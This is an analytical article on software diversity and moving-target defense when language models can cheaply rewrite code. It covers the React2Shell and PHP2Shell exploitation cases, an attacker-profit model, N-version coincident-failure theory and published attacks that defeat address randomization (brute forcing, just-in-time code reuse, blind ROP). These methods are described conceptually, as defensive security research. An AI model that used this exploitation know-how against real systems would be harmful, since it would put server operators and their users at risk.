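# Software diversity and moving-target defense when AI can rewrite code cheaply

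## Why identical software makes exploits valuable

Software diversity is a security technique in which copies of a program differ internally but do the same job, so an attack built against one copy may fail on another. In moving-target defense, a related technique, the defender keeps changing a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Researchers have studied such techniques since the early 1990s. Most early security work relied on automatic changes to a program's compiled form or its place in memory, because writing the program several times cost too much. Language models can now write whole programs cheaply, which reopens the question of how much protection different source code would give.

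### From one flaw to every server

Many websites use React Server Components to build their pages. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in this software, later nicknamed React2Shell, to the maintainers at Meta. The software turned visitors' data into live program objects without checking it properly, so a stranger could send data that made the server run a command. A fix and a public warning came out on 3 December. For *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) set up blocks of unused internet addresses to answer connections and record whatever arrived. They saw no exploit traffic before the announcement, but soon afterward automated scanners in many countries were sending exploits.

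A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break a security rule. An exploit is a working input or program that uses the vulnerability to gain something for the attacker. A vulnerability by itself is "merely a hazard", as Franz puts it in *E unibus pluram* (2010), and someone still has to work out how to use it. The React2Shell vulnerability let visitors break the rule against running commands on the server, and the exploit was a single web request that needed no password. Sophos, in *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*, cites a Shadowserver Foundation count of over 165,000 vulnerable internet addresses on 8 December, five days after the fix. A week later, Ullrich (2025), in *More React2Shell Exploits CVE-2025-55182*, guessed that attackers had already broken into every server open to the plain exploit, several times each.

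Those servers were a software monoculture, a population of machines that run the same software and so share its vulnerabilities. A monoculture lets an attacker spread the work of writing one exploit over every copy. Nobody had to study the servers individually to use the React2Shell exploit against them. If one person spent forty hours writing it, that came to less than a second of labor per vulnerable address.

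Attacks on PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, went differently in October 2026. The security firms Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI, had found two flaws in it, which *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (Calif, 2026) describes in detail. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Attackers were much slower to exploit the flaws than Germany's cyber agency had planned for. They made millions of attempts within a day, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

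*Picking apart PHP2Shell* (AndrewMohawk, 2026), a researcher's analysis of the flaws, gives part of the reason. An attacker could trigger either bug, but running a command through it also required the memory addresses inside the running PHP process, which depended on the PHP binary, the processor and the server's setup. So servers with the same bug could differ in the addresses an exploit needed. Experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability of exploits*, that as of 23 October most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

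That same day, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that the firm VulnCheck had found a way around the randomized addresses. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that by 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government. Firewalls would suit this kind of exploit because a manufacturer tends to ship the same PHP binary on the same processor in every unit of a model, though it is a guess that this is why they were compromised first. Differing addresses do not explain the whole delay, since administrators were patching all week and Japanese banks and airlines had taken services offline.

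The PHP servers differed mostly by accident and because of default settings. A defender can make copies differ on purpose by running several variants, which are versions of a program meant to do the same job. The defender can also restart each server every hour with fresh random addresses. This would be a moving-target defense, because addresses an attacker learned before a restart would be useless after it.

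### The monoculture argument and the reply to it

Cohen (1993) argued in *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution* that attacks succeed largely because defenses stay the same while attacks change. Cohen proposed automatically generating equivalent programs by reordering instructions, replacing instruction sequences with others that do the same thing, or inserting junk code. An attacker who had beaten one version might then be unable to reuse the attack on the next.

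Four years later, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) made the economic case for diversity in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. An attack script written on one machine was likely to work on thousands. If attackers had to craft every intrusion for a particular machine, their costs would rise dramatically, only sites with valuable information would be worth attacking, and those sites could pay for stronger protection. People were already discussing the idea after the Morris worm of 1988, which could infect only a few types of machine. In 2003, Dan Geer and several other security specialists turned it into a policy argument in *CyberInsecurity*, which warned that most of the world's workstations ran Microsoft Windows and were therefore vulnerable to the same attacks.

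Defenders of monoculture usually reply that it costs less to maintain and that its bugs are found sooner. Forrest and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that identical systems behave consistently, run the same applications, and are easier to debug and update. When millions of people use one program, someone soon runs into a given bug, and one fix then works for everyone.

The reply is strong on maintenance. One PHP release repaired both flaws for every site that installed it. With a thousand separately written versions of PHP, somebody would have had to check each one for the same two mistakes. The reply is less convincing on discovery. Calif recalls that Stefan Esser found the first remote vulnerability in PHP's memory-limit handling in 2004. One of the 2026 flaws arises when a memory-limit error interrupts PHP halfway through an operation, so people had not found every flaw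 in that area despite twenty-two years of attention to a very popular program.

Attackers can also find a flaw by comparing the software before and after the security update that repaired it, which security researchers call patch diffing. Franz wrote in 2010 that a significant proportion of exploits came from reverse-engineered fixes, and argued that diversity would help here too, because if every user had a unique binary, an attacker could never obtain a matching pair of vulnerable and repaired copies. That works for software whose source is secret, but it would have done little for PHP, because anybody can read the change in the public source code.

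### What can differ between two copies

Memory layout is the easiest thing to vary, and operating systems already vary it. Each time a program starts, address space layout randomization (ASLR) puts its parts in different places in memory. This disrupts attacks that depend on knowing an address, such as the buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a fixed space that is too small for it. The excess overwrites neighboring memory, including the return address, which is where the processor continues once the current function ends. To take control, the attacker needs to know how far away the return address is and what to write there. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) call ASLR a "poor man's diversity" because it shifts every address in a block of memory by the same amount, so an attacker who learns one address can work out the rest.

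The compiled instructions can differ as well. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can usually choose among many correct translations, and it can scatter instructions that do nothing among the useful ones. This disrupts code-reuse attacks, which string together fragments of the program's own machine code, because the fragments move or change their effect. Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003), in *Randomized instruction set emulation to disrupt binary code injection attacks*, went further and proposed a private instruction set for each machine or program, so that code injected from outside would be very unlikely to run as intended. Changes at this level would not affect some attacks. Forrest and colleagues point out that a typical file virus adds itself to the end of a program and inserts one jump to reach it, so shuffling the blocks of code in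 between does not stop it.

Programs with different source code can also contain different mistakes. One programmer might forget to check the length of an input, or check permission only after opening a file, where another would do it correctly. Varying the source code could therefore disrupt any attack that depends on a particular coding mistake, even if the attack doesn't rely on memory addresses.

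Some attacks exploit a program's algorithm, so rewriting the code may not stop them unless the algorithm changes too. For example, a hash table stores items in numbered slots for quick lookup, and an attacker can severely slow a server by sending items that all land in one slot. Careful coding of the same table may not help, but a variant that stores the data in a balanced tree does not slow down in this way.

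Changing the programming language can rule out a whole class of flaws. Larsen and colleagues trace almost all exploited vulnerabilities to human error combined with languages that lack strong type systems and automatic memory management. In a language that checks every array access, an attempted overflow causes an error, which may still crash the program but does not give the attacker control. Changing the language does not prevent logic errors, however. React2Shell was a flaw in code written in JavaScript, which manages memory automatically.

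Finally, the same program can run on a different operating system or processor, or with different file names or network addresses. Such changes disrupt attacks that rely on knowing how the target is set up. Forrest and colleagues expected unique names for system files to be highly effective against attacks aimed at those files, although administrators would need a secure way to translate the names back. Wang, Yeoh and colleagues use processors with different instruction sets to defeat attacks that inject or reuse machine code. Forrest and colleagues thought cryptography was more likely than diversity to help against eavesdropping and forged network addresses.

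### Breaking an exploit and removing a bug

Changes to memory layout and to compiled instructions leave the source code unchanged. Both are called layout randomization here, and they keep the bug but may break the exploit. Reimplementation means writing the source code anew, from a specification or an existing program, which may remove the bug, keep it or add another.

In a small 1997 experiment, Forrest and colleagues altered a compiler so that whenever a program set aside more than 16 bytes on the stack (the memory that holds return addresses), the compiler added a random multiple of 8 bytes, from 8 to 64. They then recompiled the Linux printing command lpr, for which an exploit already existed. The exploit gave the attacker full control of the machine by passing lpr an overlong argument. It failed against the recompiled version because the return address was no longer where the exploit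 was written to overwrite it.

But lpr still copied an overlong argument into a space too small for it. The researchers acknowledged this, describing the result as systems "vulnerable in ways different from every other computer". Each allocation had only eight possible paddings, so an attacker who could keep trying would have had little to guess. Later randomization is far stronger, and attackers have tested it much harder, but it still doesn't remove the underlying bug.

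A programming language fixes some of a program's behavior and leaves the rest arbitrary, including where things sit in memory. Forrest and colleagues proposed preserving the fixed behavior and randomizing the rest. This can break a buffer overflow exploit, which depends on the arbitrary part. Cohen counted two programs as equivalent only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Taken literally, that would protect nobody, because an equivalent program would respond to the attacker's input in the same way. The React2Shell exploit depended on how the source code handled a certain request, so every faithful recompilation would have handled that request the same way, wherever the code sat in memory.

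Only a change in the program's behavior stops an attack of that kind, and reimplementation can provide one. If the new decoding code rejects the dangerous data, the exploit fails, and so does any other exploit of the same flaw. But the new code might repeat the mistake, particularly if it is based on the old code, or it might decode safely and have a vulnerability somewhere else. Nobody can tell which of these has happened from how much the two source files differ.

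### What language models change

For decades this was mostly an academic point, because reimplementation was too expensive. Each additional source-level version needed another team of programmers. Forrest and colleagues expected changes made when a program loads to be cheapest, followed by changes made by the compiler, with asking developers to write several versions the most expensive. Compiler-made variants did become practical. Franz proposed in 2010 that app stores give every customer a unique binary, and by 2014 Larsen and colleagues could produce a diversified copy of the Firefox browser in 25 minutes of computing. In the same article they dismissed protections that need extensive changes to source code because these "simply aren't economical".

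A language model can write many versions of a program without anyone having to hire more programmers. This removes the old objection that writing them costs too much, but checking them still costs money. Franz's plan assumed compilers so reliable that nobody would need to test each binary separately. No one can assume a model's rewrites are that reliable, and testing them may well cost more than writing them.

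There are two further reasons for doubt. Separate human teams at least had separate training and habits, whereas a hundred variants from one model may all contain the same mistake. Attackers also have language models. Bartlett (2026) reported in *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70 percent of websites* that AI found the PHP flaws, and the same skill could make it easier to adapt an exploit for one variant to work on another.

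The claim to test concerns two populations of machines that do the same job. In one, every machine runs the same program. In the other, the machines are divided among many variants of that program, which language models have reimplemented. In each population, an attacker finds a vulnerability in one copy and builds a working exploit for it. The claim is that the attacker gains less from the second population, after subtracting the effort of adapting the exploit to each further variant worth reaching, and that this reduction outweighs both the new vulnerabilities that rewriting introduces and the resources the defender uses to produce, check and maintain the variants.

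## What theory predicts about exploit value and shared failures

How much diversity costs an attacker depends on a few quantities, and a simple model shows how they combine. Suppose N machines do the same job, and control of each one is worth g dollars to the attacker. The machines run k variants, each on an equal share of them. Finding a vulnerability in one variant and building a working exploit costs D. Making that exploit work on one more variant costs a, the adaptation cost. An attacker who goes after every machine then earns

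gN − D − (k − 1)a

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack in nearly the same way, as profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. The model here adds only *a*, the cost of adapting the exploit to a variant. More variants don't change the total value of the machines, but the attacker has to pay *a* again for each one.

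The table uses invented figures to illustrate an attack on 100,000 machines worth $1 each, where the first exploit costs $50,000 and adaptation costs $2,000. The right-hand column shows the same attack after both costs fall a hundredfold.

| Variants | Profit if D = $50,000 and a = $2,000 | Profit if D = $500 and a = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $99,500 |
| 2 | $48,000 | $99,480 |
| 10 | $32,000 | $99,320 |
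| 26 | $0 | $99,000 |
| 4,976 | large loss | $0 |

A second variant costs the attacker almost nothing, which fits Schneier's remark in *Software Monoculture* that two is little better than one. The attacker's profit reaches zero at 26 variants under the higher costs and at about 4,976, or one for every 20 machines, under the lower costs.

No single machine in this example is worth a $50,000 exploit. But Schechter and Smith (2003) warned in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* that an organization using common software may not be safe even if breaking in costs more than its own data would fetch. They made an exception for an organization that could "afford to build every system it uses from scratch", and cheap rewriting might make such organizations common.

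### Which costs matter most

Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even number of variants, k = 1 + (gN − D)/a. If D, the cost of the first exploit, falls from $50,000 to $2,000, the break-even number rises from 26 to 50. If a, the cost of adapting the exploit to another variant, falls by the same factor, to $80, it rises to 626. A defender who relies on diversity should therefore worry more about cheap adaptation than about cheap first exploits.

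High fixed costs have long protected unpopular software. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have mostly left small programs alone. A rare variant would be protected in the same way. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to weaken this protection by finding easy bugs in thousands of lesser-used products. They don't think the models' unreliability will help defenders much, because if a tenth of the attempted exploits fail, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. They also expect g to rise, because a model can read a victim's files and infer what that person would pay most to keep private. At the example's original costs, doubling g to $2 raises the break-even point from 26 variants to 76.

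The defender also pays for each variant. If producing and checking one costs $100, the defender spends almost $500,000 on 4,976 variants to stop an attacker from earning $100,000. That might still be worthwhile, since a break-in can cost the victim far more than it earns the attacker. But the defender is at a disadvantage if making a variant costs more than it costs the attacker to adapt to it.

Assuming equal shares favors the defender. Suppose instead that 60,000 machines stay on the standard version and 25 rewrites divide the other 40,000 equally. There are still 26 variants, but each rewrite runs on only 1,600 machines, too few to justify the $2,000 cost of adapting the exploit. The attacker targets only the standard version, spends $50,000 and makes a profit of $10,000.

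Using a single figure for D is also a simplification. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a 2026 paper on the economics of bugs, distinguishes bugs, proofs of concept and exploit chains, which have different buyers and prices. Once somebody publishes a working exploit, D is close to zero for everyone else. In the example, a copycat would find it worthwhile to adapt a published exploit to every variant as long as there were fewer than 50.

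Attackers can also lose an exploit by using it. Schechter and Smith considered a thief who robs one victim after another, and valued the thief's exploit at the expected profit per theft divided by the probability that a theft exposes the exploit and leads to a patch. If each theft brings in $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of exposing the exploit, the exploit is worth $100,000. At 2 percent, it is worth $50,000. Diversity could plausibly raise the chance of exposure, because an exploit aimed at the wrong variant may crash it and leave evidence. Schechter and Smith made a similar point about automated attacks, which rely on fixed assumptions about their targets and may give the thief away when those assumptions are wrong. But the defender may need longer to patch every variant.

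Moving-target defense adds time to the model. Suppose each machine yields $1 a month and the defender moves all 100,000 of them to a new variant every month. The attacker then has to pay $2,000 a month to keep a monthly income of $100,000, which would hardly deter anyone. The defense works far better if adapting the exploit takes longer than a month, because the defender then replaces each variant before the exploit for it is ready.

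This analysis concerns attackers who want money. Reaching all 26 variants in the first example costs $100,000 in total, and a government that wanted access to those machines for another reason might well pay it.

### Why separately written versions fail together

The profit formula includes a separate cost to the attacker for every variant. If many variants contain the same mistake, one exploit may work on all of them unchanged, in which case the formula overstates the attacker's cost. The mathematics of shared mistakes comes from research on N-version programming, in which engineers run several separately written versions of a program and compare or vote on their outputs. That research dealt with accidental failures, mostly in systems such as aircraft controls and reactor protection.

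Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written by separate teams should be expected to fail together more often than early advocates had hoped. Those advocates hoped the programs would fail independently, so that two versions that each failed once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee imagined the population of programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of them that fail on input x, which is also the chance that a version picked at random fails on x.

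Now pick two versions at random, so that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in use, average θ(x)² over the inputs that users send, giving each input its proper weight. The variance of a quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

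P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs. Independent failure would give only E[θ]². A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, which would mean that no input is harder to handle than any other. Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are difficult, that each difficult input makes half of all versions fail, and that no version fails on the rest. A random version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and independence predicts that two versions fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times higher. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that when one version fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other version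 is more likely to fail too. In this example, the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. This can happen even if the programmers never talked to each other or copied anything.

More reliable programs don't necessarily fail more independently. Eckhardt and Lee compared the problem to tossing two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally common, both coins land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. If tails represents failure, each coin fails half the time, but the coins are nearly independent because the conditions differ so little. Almost perfect programs that tend to fail on the same few inputs are much further from independence.

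Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they analyzed majority-vote systems using distributions they thought plausible. In one, a single version failed on average twice in 10,000 uses. Keeping the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion would have required five versions if failures were independent, but it required seventeen with the assumed variation in difficulty. But on an input that causes 60 percent of the versions in the population to fail, adding versions to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

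The derivation also applies to programs written by AI. If one language model writes all the variants from one prompt, θ(x) is the share of its programs that fail on x, and a shared blind spot is an input, or a family of inputs, where that share is high. Shared failures have already appeared in practice. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports 429 coincident failures on randomly drawn inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

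### Different methods on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them come from different ones. One team might have to use a different programming language or a different way of testing, and would find different inputs difficult. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that random programs made by methods A and B fail on x, then

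P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs and negative when one does well where the other does badly. If it is negative, the pair is more reliable than two programs that fail independently.

For example, suppose 1 percent of inputs are extremely long and another 1 percent are deeply nested. Method A's programs fail half the time on the long inputs and never on anything else, and method B's programs do the same on the nested ones. Each program fails with probability 0.005, as before, but no input causes programs from both methods to fail. The covariance is −0.000025, which cancels the 0.000025 probability of shared failure that independence predicts.

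Real methods are unlikely to be so complementary. Suppose instead that each method also has a 10 percent failure rate on the inputs that trouble the other. Two programs made by method A now fail together with probability 0.0026. An A program and a B program fail together with probability 0.001, which is lower but still about 28 times what it would be if their failures were independent. The covariance is positive simply because 98 percent of the inputs are easy for both methods. So using different methods can reduce shared failures a good deal even when the failures are far from independent.

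Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) did observe negative covariance on small problems when they paired certain groups of human-written programs with AI-written ones.

It therefore makes sense to spread the work over several methods, provided they are about equally good. Littlewood and Miller proved that with five versions and three such methods, a two-two-one split is better than three-one-one if the system works as long as any version does. But if method B is much worse than method A, a pair with one program from each can fail more often than two A programs, however different the methods' weaknesses are. Majority voting is even less predictable, and in some contrived cases three methods do worse than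 one. These results are also averages over all the programs a method could produce, so a particular pair may do much better or worse and needs testing.

### When the attacker chooses the input

The formulas weight each input by how often it comes up in ordinary use. An input that users almost never send barely affects the result, so a reliability engineer can reasonably neglect it, but an attacker can send it to every machine on the internet.

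In the earlier example, half of all versions fail on 1 percent of inputs. If those inputs were one in a billion instead, a random version would fail once in two billion uses, and a test with a million random inputs would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing. But if an attacker knows one of the bad inputs, and it does something useful such as running a command, that input still works on about half the versions. The attacker can reach as many machines as before, even though the average of θ has fallen by a factor of ten million. For security, then, the largest value of θ(x) matters more than the average. Here θ(x) means the chance that x successfully exploits a random version, not just that it causes a failure, because an input that only produces a wrong answer may be of no use to an attacker.

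In the profit model, an exploit that works unchanged on a share s of the machines pays for itself once sgN exceeds D, no matter how many variants there are. At the original costs, more than half the machines must share the flaw. With D at $500, just over 0.5 percent is enough, so a defender could deploy 5,000 variants and the attacker would still profit if 30 of them contained the same mistake.

The other effect favors the defender. If a rewrite removes the flaw altogether, the attacker has nothing to adapt and must find a new vulnerability, at a cost closer to D than to a. If every variant needed its own $50,000 exploit, two variants would reduce the profit in the first example to zero, compared with 26 when adaptation costs $2,000. With $500 exploits, it would take 200 variants, compared with 4,976 when the exploit can be adapted. Having few shared flaws can therefore be worth more than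 having many variants.

The largest θ(x) may exaggerate the danger, because the attacker doesn't know which input it belongs to and may never find it. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) defend the use of probability on similar grounds, because an attacker acts deliberately but is still uncertain about the system, and its owner is uncertain about what the attacker will try. They apply the covariance formula to a pair of intrusion detectors, with x standing for an attack and θ(x) for the chance that a detector misses it. The formula still holds as long as the average is taken over attacks instead of ordinary inputs.

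Attackers control the mix of attacks, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge, and may use a hole intensively once they find it. A figure that was right before the discovery can be badly wrong the day after. In the extreme case, every attack uses the same input, so the variance in difficulty is zero. Randomly chosen variants then fail independently, but each has a 50% chance of failing.

Attackers may not need much luck to find such an input. If they can use the language model that wrote the defender's variants, they can generate a few hundred variants of their own and search for inputs that break many of them, without sending anything to the defender's machines.

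### Keeping a service running and keeping a secret

In the profit model, an attacker who captures twice as many machines earns twice as much. Other attackers may want to shut down a whole service or steal one secret that every machine holds, and diversity affects these two goals in opposite ways.

Suppose each variant has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that an attacker can find, independently of the others. If all the machines run the same variant, there is a 2 percent chance that all of them are open to attack and a 98 percent chance that none are. With 50 variants, the chance that every one is flawed is 0.02^50, which is effectively zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. On average, 2 percent of the machines are open to attack in both cases, but diversity makes it much less likely that all of them are and much more likely that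 a small share are.

That tradeoff suits a service that can run on whatever machines are left. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which computers rely on to look up addresses and which were meant to keep the system going if even one survived. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, 13 servers mean 13 times the work. If all 13 have the same back door, the extra servers add almost no protection, and running different software on them helps. Different software doesn't help if an attacker can take over one server and use it to corrupt the rest, because the system is then only as secure as its weakest server.

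A secret copied to every machine has the same weakness. The attacker needs only one copy, so if the secret is a signing key worth $100,000, the profit is $100,000 minus D whether there is one variant or a thousand. With a thousand, the attacker can also pick the one that is easiest to break. Schneier made this objection to diverse networks in general, arguing that a network is roughly as secure as its least secure component, so adding different components can make it less secure.

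The defender can avoid this problem with secret sharing, a technique Littlewood and Strigini mention, which splits a secret among several servers so that a thief has to break into a certain number of them to recover it. If each of the 50 variants runs on one server and it takes five shares to rebuild the key, the chance that at least five variants are flawed is about 0.3 percent, compared with 64 percent for a key copied everywhere and 2 percent for a monoculture.

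These figures assume independent flaws. Shared blind spots can lower the risk to the copied secret while raising it for the service and the split key. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the specification contains a trap that half of all variants fall into, and that the variants have no other flaws. Each variant still has a 2 percent chance of being flawed. The chance that at least one is flawed, which is enough to expose the copied secret, falls from 64 percent to about 4 percent. But the service now has a 4 percent chance of losing around half its machines at once, which would almost never happen with independent flaws. The risk to the split key rises from 0.3 percent to about 4 percent, which is higher than in the monoculture.

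Reimplementation creates the any-one-breach problem because each new program is another chance to make a serious mistake. Layout randomization leaves the source code alone, so the 2 percent figure doesn't change, and the attacker may still have to adapt the exploit to each machine. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, reached a compatible conclusion by considering how attackers would react, and called a monoculture combined with automated diversity a very sensible defense. Its value depends on how hard it is for attackers to discover or get around the randomized layout.

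## Attacks on randomized programs

Layout randomization gives every machine its own variant with almost no overhead, which by the profit formula should make attacks unprofitable. How well this works depends on how much effort an attacker needs to work out one machine's layout. Researchers have measured this by attacking randomized programs, and in several experiments it took seconds or minutes of computer time.

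### How address randomization works

To apply ASLR, the operating system picks a random number for each large region of a program's memory, such as the stack or the shared libraries, and shifts the whole region by that amount. It also adjusts the program's internal references, so the program runs as before. But an exploit that contains a fixed address jumps to the wrong place, and the program usually crashes.

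Operating systems now block programs from running anything stored in memory meant for data, so attackers have to reuse code the program already contains. This makes them depend on addresses more than they once did. They often reuse code from libc, the standard C library. Nearly every Unix program loads it, and it includes a function for running system commands.

The protection depends on how many positions a memory region can take. PaX, an early form of ASLR for Linux, worked with 32-bit addresses. It couldn't change the lowest 12 bits, because the processor handles memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and it kept the top 4 fixed so that programs could reserve large blocks. That left 16 random bits for the libraries, or 65,536 possible positions.

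### Guessing the layout

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested whether 65,536 positions were enough. They added a buffer overflow, modeled on a real one in an Oracle module, to the Apache web server and attacked it over a local network. A wrong guess crashed the worker process handling the connection, but Apache replaced it with one that had the same layout, so the attacker could rule out that position and try another. A right guess made the connection hang, which revealed the position of the whole library. Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds.

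In the earlier example with 100,000 machines, adapting an exploit to another variant cost $2,000. If an hour of computing costs ten cents, the 216 seconds needed to work out one machine's layout cost less than a cent, and an attacker could do it for all 100,000 machines for about $600. Shacham and colleagues concluded that the only benefit of this kind of ASLR on 32-bit machines was slowing worms a little.

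Shacham and colleagues doubted that noticing an attack like this would help a defender much, though it crashes the server thousands of times and ought to be noticed. Few administrators could diagnose the problem in under four minutes. If a monitoring program shuts the server down automatically, anyone who can crash the server can take the site offline. If the program tolerates nine crashes a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and will find the layout in two and a half days on average. Blocking the sender's address doesn't stop an attacker who controls many machines and uses each one once.

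Longer addresses help much more. The researchers expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits. At 100 guesses a second, roughly the pace of their attack, finding the right position would take about 170 years on average. Real systems have turned out to have fewer random bits. *LIPPEN* (2026), a proposal for encrypting memory addresses in hardware, puts ASLR at 19 to 28 bits, which would take an average of about 45 minutes to 16 days to guess at the same pace.

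### Changing the layout between guesses

Shacham and colleagues proved that a moving-target defense at most doubles the attacker's work, even though changing the layout makes the attacker's list of wrong positions useless.

Let b be the number of random bits, so that there are N = 2^b equally likely positions. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker tries each position once. The right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so the expected number of tries is

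(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2 ≈ 2^(b−1)

If the defender picks a new layout after every guess, the attacker can never rule anything out. Every guess succeeds with probability 1/N, whatever happened before, and the expected number of tries is

N = 2^b

With 16 random bits, changing the layout after every failed guess raises the average number of guesses an attacker needs from about 32,768 to 65,536. Adding one random bit to a fixed layout would have the same effect. Changing the layout several times between guesses doesn't raise the average further, because the next guess already has only one chance in 65,536 of being right.

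Changing the layout less often weakens the defense very little. Suppose there are N possible layouts and the defender re-randomizes after every m guesses. A round of m different guesses succeeds with probability m/N, so the attacker goes through an average of N/m − 1 failed rounds before a successful one. In the successful round, the right guess comes at position (m + 1)/2 on average, so the expected total is N − (m − 1)/2 guesses. With N = 65,536 and m = 1,000, the average is about 65,036, almost the same as the 65,536 guesses needed when the layout changes after every guess.

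With re-randomization, an attacker can no longer be certain of guessing the layout. Guessing a fixed 16-bit layout takes at most 65,536 tries, but if the layout changes after every try, that many guesses all fail about 37 percent of the time.

### What the multicompiler changes

ASLR only moves whole blocks of memory, while a multicompiler, the tool behind Franz's plan for unique binaries, also varies their contents. It translates source code as usual until the late stage where it chooses and arranges machine instructions, then makes some of those choices at random. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) describes an open-source multicompiler that produces a different program for each random number, or seed, it starts from. It can reorder functions, rearrange the stack, change which processor registers hold which values, and insert instructions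 that do nothing.

A multicompiler changes the program file itself, whereas ASLR loads the same file at different memory addresses on each run. With a multicompiler, an attacker cannot assume that the victim's copy contains the same code fragments, at the same distances from one another, as the attacker's own copy.

Larsen and colleagues found that their multicompiler removed up to 99.95 percent of the original program's gadgets, the short fragments of code that attackers string together. Programs ran about 5 percent slower, or about 1 percent slower when the compiler made fewer changes to the most heavily used code. Making fewer changes left attackers with 1 to 30 percent more gadgets, which is still very few. Exploits that two published attack tools built for the original program failed against the diversified copies.

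The changes that diversify a program must not alter what it does. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of automated diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, points out that a compiler has no information about what a program is for, so it generally can't replace one algorithm with another. The survey also describes some practical problems. Developers use crash reports to find and rank bugs, but the same crash looks different on every diversified copy. Each copy may also need its own version of a patch.

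The 99.95 percent figure applies to an attacker who prepares everything in advance from another copy of the program. It doesn't measure how many usable gadgets the new copy contains, which is what matters to an attacker who can read the victim's memory.

### Reading the layout instead of guessing it

Some bugs let an attacker read private memory, often repeatedly. Repeated reads can defeat finer-grained randomization, which was meant to ensure that one leaked address would no longer be enough for an attack, as it is against ordinary ASLR. Snow, Monrose and colleagues demonstrated this in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013). Their attack runs a script in the victim's browser that starts from one known code address, reads the code there, and follows its references to more code. Once the script has found enough gadgets, it assembles an attack for that copy of the program.

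An attack on Internet Explorer 8 through a real vulnerability took 22.5 seconds to open the Windows calculator, a common harmless way to prove control. Nobody had published a suitable exploit for Internet Explorer 10, so the researchers wrote a browser plugin with deliberate bugs. The attack took 15.4 seconds using one bug and 2.3 seconds using another. In tests on a snapshot of Internet Explorer's memory, the attack script could build a working attack from 78 percent of the 7,398 possible starting pages.

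These browsers were not running fine-grained randomization, although the script didn't rely on knowing the layout in advance. Snow and colleagues also tried a fine-grained randomizer whose designers had reported that it eliminated about 10 percent of useful gadgets and probably broke another 80 percent. The programs it produced crashed, so Snow and colleagues instead searched 52 randomized libraries loaded into a test program. They found slightly more gadgets than in the original libraries, probably because the rewriting had created new ones. Both results can be true because the designers counted only the original gadgets that survived, while Snow and colleagues counted all the gadgets present.

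*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker can also learn a layout from crashes, without a bug that reveals memory. The attack needs a buffer overflow on the stack and a server that restarts its workers with the same layout. The attacker overwrites a hidden address one byte at a time and checks whether the worker crashes, which confirms each byte separately. Similarly, a three-digit lock takes up to 1,000 tries if it opens only when all the digits are right, but at most 30 if each wheel clicks at the right digit. On 64-bit Linux, this cut the average number of requests needed to defeat ASLR from 2^27, about 134 million, to 640.

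The complete attack took fewer than 4,000 requests and about 20 minutes. It worked against the web server nginx, the database MySQL with a vulnerable encryption library, and a small server that a colleague had written and kept secret from the researchers. Because the attack never required a copy of the program, it weakens any defense that relies on giving each customer a unique binary. Bittau and colleagues warned that keeping the binary secret or deliberately altering it might not be effective.

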